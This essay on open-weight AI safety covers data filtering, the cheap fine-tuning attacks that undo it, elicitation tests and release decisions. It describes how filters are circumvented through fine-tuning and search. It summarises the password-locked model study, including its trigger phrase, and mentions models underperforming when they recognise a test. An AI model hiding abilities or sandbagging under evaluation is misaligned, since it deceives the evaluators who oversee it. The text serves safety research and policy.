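The resistance that filtering provides is modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data will be harder to get, because the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make. This is a real obstacle for an attacker starting from nothing, but not if another open-weight model of similar strength already contains the knowledge. The attacker could use that model to write the training examples, or simply use it instead. Filtering therefore protects the public only if the developers of every comparable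 open model do it.

Filtering pretraining data is also much less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at removing knowledge. Earlier groups filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive, or try to comply with a harmful request, without precise knowledge. Scientific facts, by contrast, appear in a small share of documents, so dropping those documents removes the facts.

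### When the missing facts are in the prompt

The filter's main weakness is that it affects only what the model remembers. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A post-training defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this, so each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. Every defence they tried failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

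They try to reassure readers about search tools, which put such text into the prompt automatically. If the facts are easy to find, they argue, a person could look them up without the model, so the model adds little. That is a fair argument for a 6.9-billion-parameter model answering questions about one abstract, but it becomes weaker as the model reading the search results becomes more capable.

### Stronger filters

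Research in 2026 has mostly tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a harmless article could stay in the data with only its one hazardous paragraph removed. They tested this by filtering out medicine, because their models were too small to show any truly dangerous ability, and aimed to leave the neighbouring subject of biology intact.

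The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead reduced this 7,000-fold gap to about 30-fold. The first model scored around chance on two medical examinations, lost a little ability in biology and had no measurable loss elsewhere. Restoring it to the level of an unfiltered model took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as restoring a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after pretraining.

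The filter worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because most earlier defences did not. But the trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining compute, to recover the filtered ability, and they suspect that a large enough model could learn a subject from the few examples that any filter misses. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, similarly learned basic French from phrases occasionally quoted in its English training documents.

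Labelling gets harder with scale too. Rathi and Radford used models much stronger than their own to decide which tokens were medical, but a company training the strongest model has no stronger one to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that filtering enormous datasets costs money, filters make mistakes, and removing data can lower the quality of the rest.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained a model on filtered data and regularly took reversed training steps on medical text to make the model worse at predicting it. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

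Other researchers propose letting the model learn everything and then removing part of what it learned. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) covers methods that steer hazardous knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before release. In principle, a company could keep the full model for itself and release the reduced one to the public. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown this kind of separation only at small scale.

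Developers of models trained on genetic sequences already use filtering. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the open version's training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that further training on the excluded genomes can improve some of Evo 2's worrying abilities. Nobody knows how capable Evo 2 would have been without the filter, so the filter's effect is unknown.

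### The falling price of undoing a filter

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, discusses how long tamper resistance will last. It estimates that the fine-tuning the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood cost about $200. Since that attack failed, a successful one must cost more, but nobody has measured how much more.

The post then applies Epoch AI's estimates that hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper and algorithms need three times less compute each year. At those rates, the cost of an attack falls 4.2-fold a year, or about 74-fold over three years (4.2³ ≈ 74). To keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, a defence would have to make an attack cost about $740,000 today, or about $27,000 if only hardware improved.

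The cost of training a similar model from scratch also limits what an attacker will pay to undo a filter, and that cost is falling too. By the post's estimate, Evo 2 cost about $10 million to train. At the faster rate, training it would cost under $100,000 in a little over three years.

These calculations assume smooth trends that may not hold, and they leave out the cost of specialist data, which falls more slowly than the price of computation. They also leave out the rest of the attacker's project. According to the post, somebody who can pay for laboratory work to make a weapon probably won't give up over a $10,000 computing bill. But the post is right that filtering can delay an attacker. The length of the delay depends on model size, and existing measurements stop at a few billion parameters.

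### Why reasoning can't be filtered out

Every successful filter so far has removed a particular subject from the training data, but reasoning isn't a subject. Models learn to check results, split problems into cases and notice contradictions from mathematics, program code, court judgments, forum arguments and many other kinds of document. A developer could weaken a model's reasoning by removing these documents, which would leave it closer to Qwen1.5. That model did poorly when fine-tuned on the LIMO examples, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the poorer mathematics and code data in its training. Few people would want to use such a model for medicine, programming or school homework, because those tasks use the same reasoning ability.

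Hacking ability is hard to filter out of training data because a model that can repair software has to understand how software goes wrong, which is also what an attacker needs to know. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this problem as open, along with the question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that would pass every filter.

GLM-5.3 suggests that a model's hacking skills can improve more than its developer planned. Z.ai built it mainly for programming and long tasks, and says its hacking skills developed faster than expected. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome, it scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. Z.ai's score for the older model is close to the 21.4% that CAISI measured, so the figures are probably reliable. Z.ai has not said how far hacking material in the training data contributed to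 the increase.

Even in a subject that a filter can handle, perfect filtering might not be enough to limit what a model can do. Suppose a developer removed every document about dangerous pathogens from the pretraining data of a model that reasons as well as the best models of late 2026. If that model were connected to a search engine, it might find some of the missing information and reason about it.

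*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes an execution bottleneck, where a model could reach the solution by its own reasoning but doesn't do so reliably, from a knowledge bottleneck, where further reasoning alone can't supply what is missing. The cheap fine-tunes of 2025 mostly relieved execution bottlenecks. A filter creates a knowledge bottleneck, which a search engine can relieve. The filter removed documents from a collection of mostly public web pages, so much of what it removed is still online for the model to find and read.

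At this point the reassurance from O'Brien and colleagues fails, because a model's initial lack of knowledge matters less the better it reasons. A person could run the same searches, but few could read several hundred papers in a weekend, work out which results contradict each other and fill the gaps by inference.

The filter still does some good because the model has to search for the information it lacks, and its queries leave records with search companies and journals. It can't look up facts that experts have never published, but those were unavailable to it before the filter too. Rathi and Radford add that a model with no knowledge of a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives a monitor more text to inspect. That helps a company watching its own servers, but nobody is monitoring a model on a private machine.

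So the fourth step of the argument holds for narrow bodies of fact, mainly in biology and chemistry, where a limit built into the base model lasts much longer than any limit developers have added later. It doesn't hold for general reasoning, because a developer can't build in such a limit without ruining the product. The available evidence suggests that it doesn't hold for hacking either.

### Testing what an outsider could bring out

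A test of the released model alone understates what a capable outsider could get from the weights, as the s1 fine-tune showed for Qwen2.5.

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, checked whether testers can find an ability that a model doesn't show. Nobody knows which abilities real models have but don't show, so the researchers hid one on purpose. They trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password (by default, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") and a weaker model's answers otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong answers as a tester would, without using the password.

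Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring out a hidden ability. The finding supports both sides of the debate over limits, since testers can usually uncover such an ability if they try, and so can anyone else with the weights. It also gives developers a way to test models that do worse when they recognise a test, which Tse and colleagues consider a growing problem. But the method depends on good demonstrations, which testers may not have for the most dangerous tasks. When they had little to train on, a failed attempt to bring out an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

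OpenAI applied this logic before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers, acting as attackers, trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and compared it with other open and closed models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains the release decision in terms of two questions.

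OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level, even after training with OpenAI's methods. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most tests, it found that another open model already scored at or near the same level.

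This is the right kind of test, and few open-weight developers had published anything like it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues report that the gap between models with and without safeguards widens as models grow, so it matters more for better models.

OpenAI's answers are less conclusive than they look, however, because the company chose the danger level and judged the result itself. Its comparison with existing models also becomes more misleading over time. If every developer compares its model only with the last one, each release can pass as a small improvement while the total risk keeps rising.

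Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of outsider: ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like the model developer's own. Since a professional team can publish an improved or unlocked copy, the test should assume the most capable attacker who might be willing to share the result, rather than the typical user. For a filtered model, the test should also include relevant documents in the prompt, a search tool and a budget of several hundred attempts.

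### A margin for later improvement

A worst-case test before release can only use methods available at the time. If Alibaba had run one on Qwen2.5 in September 2024, its testers could not have used the R1 traces that later improved s1.1.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023), published before anyone had released a reasoning model, surveyed improvements that developers make after pretraining, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. It expressed each as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most of the gains were more than fivefold. The paper recommends that developers and regulators keep a safety buffer by acting before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, to leave room for later improvements.

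Suppose a developer believes that a danger begins at the ability of a model pretrained in the ordinary way with 10^26 operations, and expects later improvements to be worth a factor of 20 altogether. It should then release the weights only if its best attempt today makes the model perform like one trained with less than

10^26 / 20 = 5 × 10^24 operations.

The factor is a guess, and the gain from a single improvement is often narrow, so a developer needs a separate estimate for each kind of danger. The growth of reasoning models is a reason to use a larger factor, because users can keep improving these models' results by giving them more compute, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. The same assessment gave Google DeepMind's framework only 25% for explaining how it allows for such gains, although the framework mentions a safety buffer.

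Open-weight models need a larger safety margin than closed ones. A company can retest a closed model every few months and tighten its safeguards when someone invents a better elicitation method, but published weights have to remain acceptably safe for as long as anyone would want to use them. That may be a year or two, until better open models replace them, although a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task could stay useful for longer.

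### Release decisions

If a developer's tests reveal a danger, publishing the finished assistant while keeping the base model private achieves little. The s1 team built its reasoning model from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, and further training easily removes refusals from a finished model. Withholding both works as long as the developer can keep the weights from being stolen.

Staged release, which widens access step by step, lies between those two choices. Z.ai tried this with GLM-5.3. It presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, because the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested it first in controlled settings, and wider access through an interface followed. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after what IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*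 (2026) describes as two extra weeks of safety evaluation.

Two weeks may be enough to finish an evaluation, but it is a short time to patch vulnerable software. Within two months, GLM-5.3 was turning Firefox security fixes into working attacks. A stage helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for them to find and patch the holes the model can find, so its length should depend on how quickly they do that, not on when the developer's tests end. The licence is no substitute, because it requires a security review only from companies with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, and attackers would ignore it.

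Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and giving vetted users a fully capable one. They had closed models in mind, but a developer could also publish only the filtered model's weights. The developer would not need to pretrain twice, because it has the removed data and could train the filtered model on it at reasonable cost. Vaccine researchers would keep a useful tool, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, and scientists in countries with few connections to the developer would probably wait longest for access.

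Other measures target how people use a model instead of changing the model itself. Making a biological weapon takes materials and a laboratory as well as instructions, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. This works regardless of which model the buyer used or how little the fine-tuning cost. Hacking has no comparable bottleneck. The nearest equivalents are the companies that host models and rent out GPUs. They can ask who their customers are, but a group with its own machines doesn't need them.

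Society can also get better at withstanding misuse. Tse and colleagues allow for this in their risk thresholds. They consider a release too risky when the model's capabilities, the setting in which people use it and the people who might misuse it together pose more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be unacceptable in 2026 and acceptable in 2028 if, in the meantime, DNA companies started screening orders and software makers started patching faster. They say less about how a release reaches every country at once. A hospital with old computers and no security staff faces the same attackers without the benefit of a rich country's defences.

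Keeping weights closed gives up benefits that a safety argument can easily overlook. A clinic can run an open model on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can train a model to serve them. Security teams can study and adapt an open model without depending on a foreign supplier that might cut them off. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims, and almost everything researchers know about whether reasoning was already in the base model comes from weights released by Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Tse and colleagues, who make much of this case, include employees of a company whose business depends on open releases, but that doesn't make the benefits any less real. Their framework quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has no such interest, as accepting that these benefits may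 outweigh the added risk.

For most models, the benefits of publication outweigh the risks. A new open model that is no better at anything dangerous than one already on the internet adds very little risk, and withholding it would deprive its users of a good deal. Filtering a narrow set of hazardous biology from the training data is cheap enough to be worth doing anyway. The decision is difficult for the few open models that are better at hacking or biology than any before them. Their developers should compare them with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of two years earlier, instead of with last month's release.
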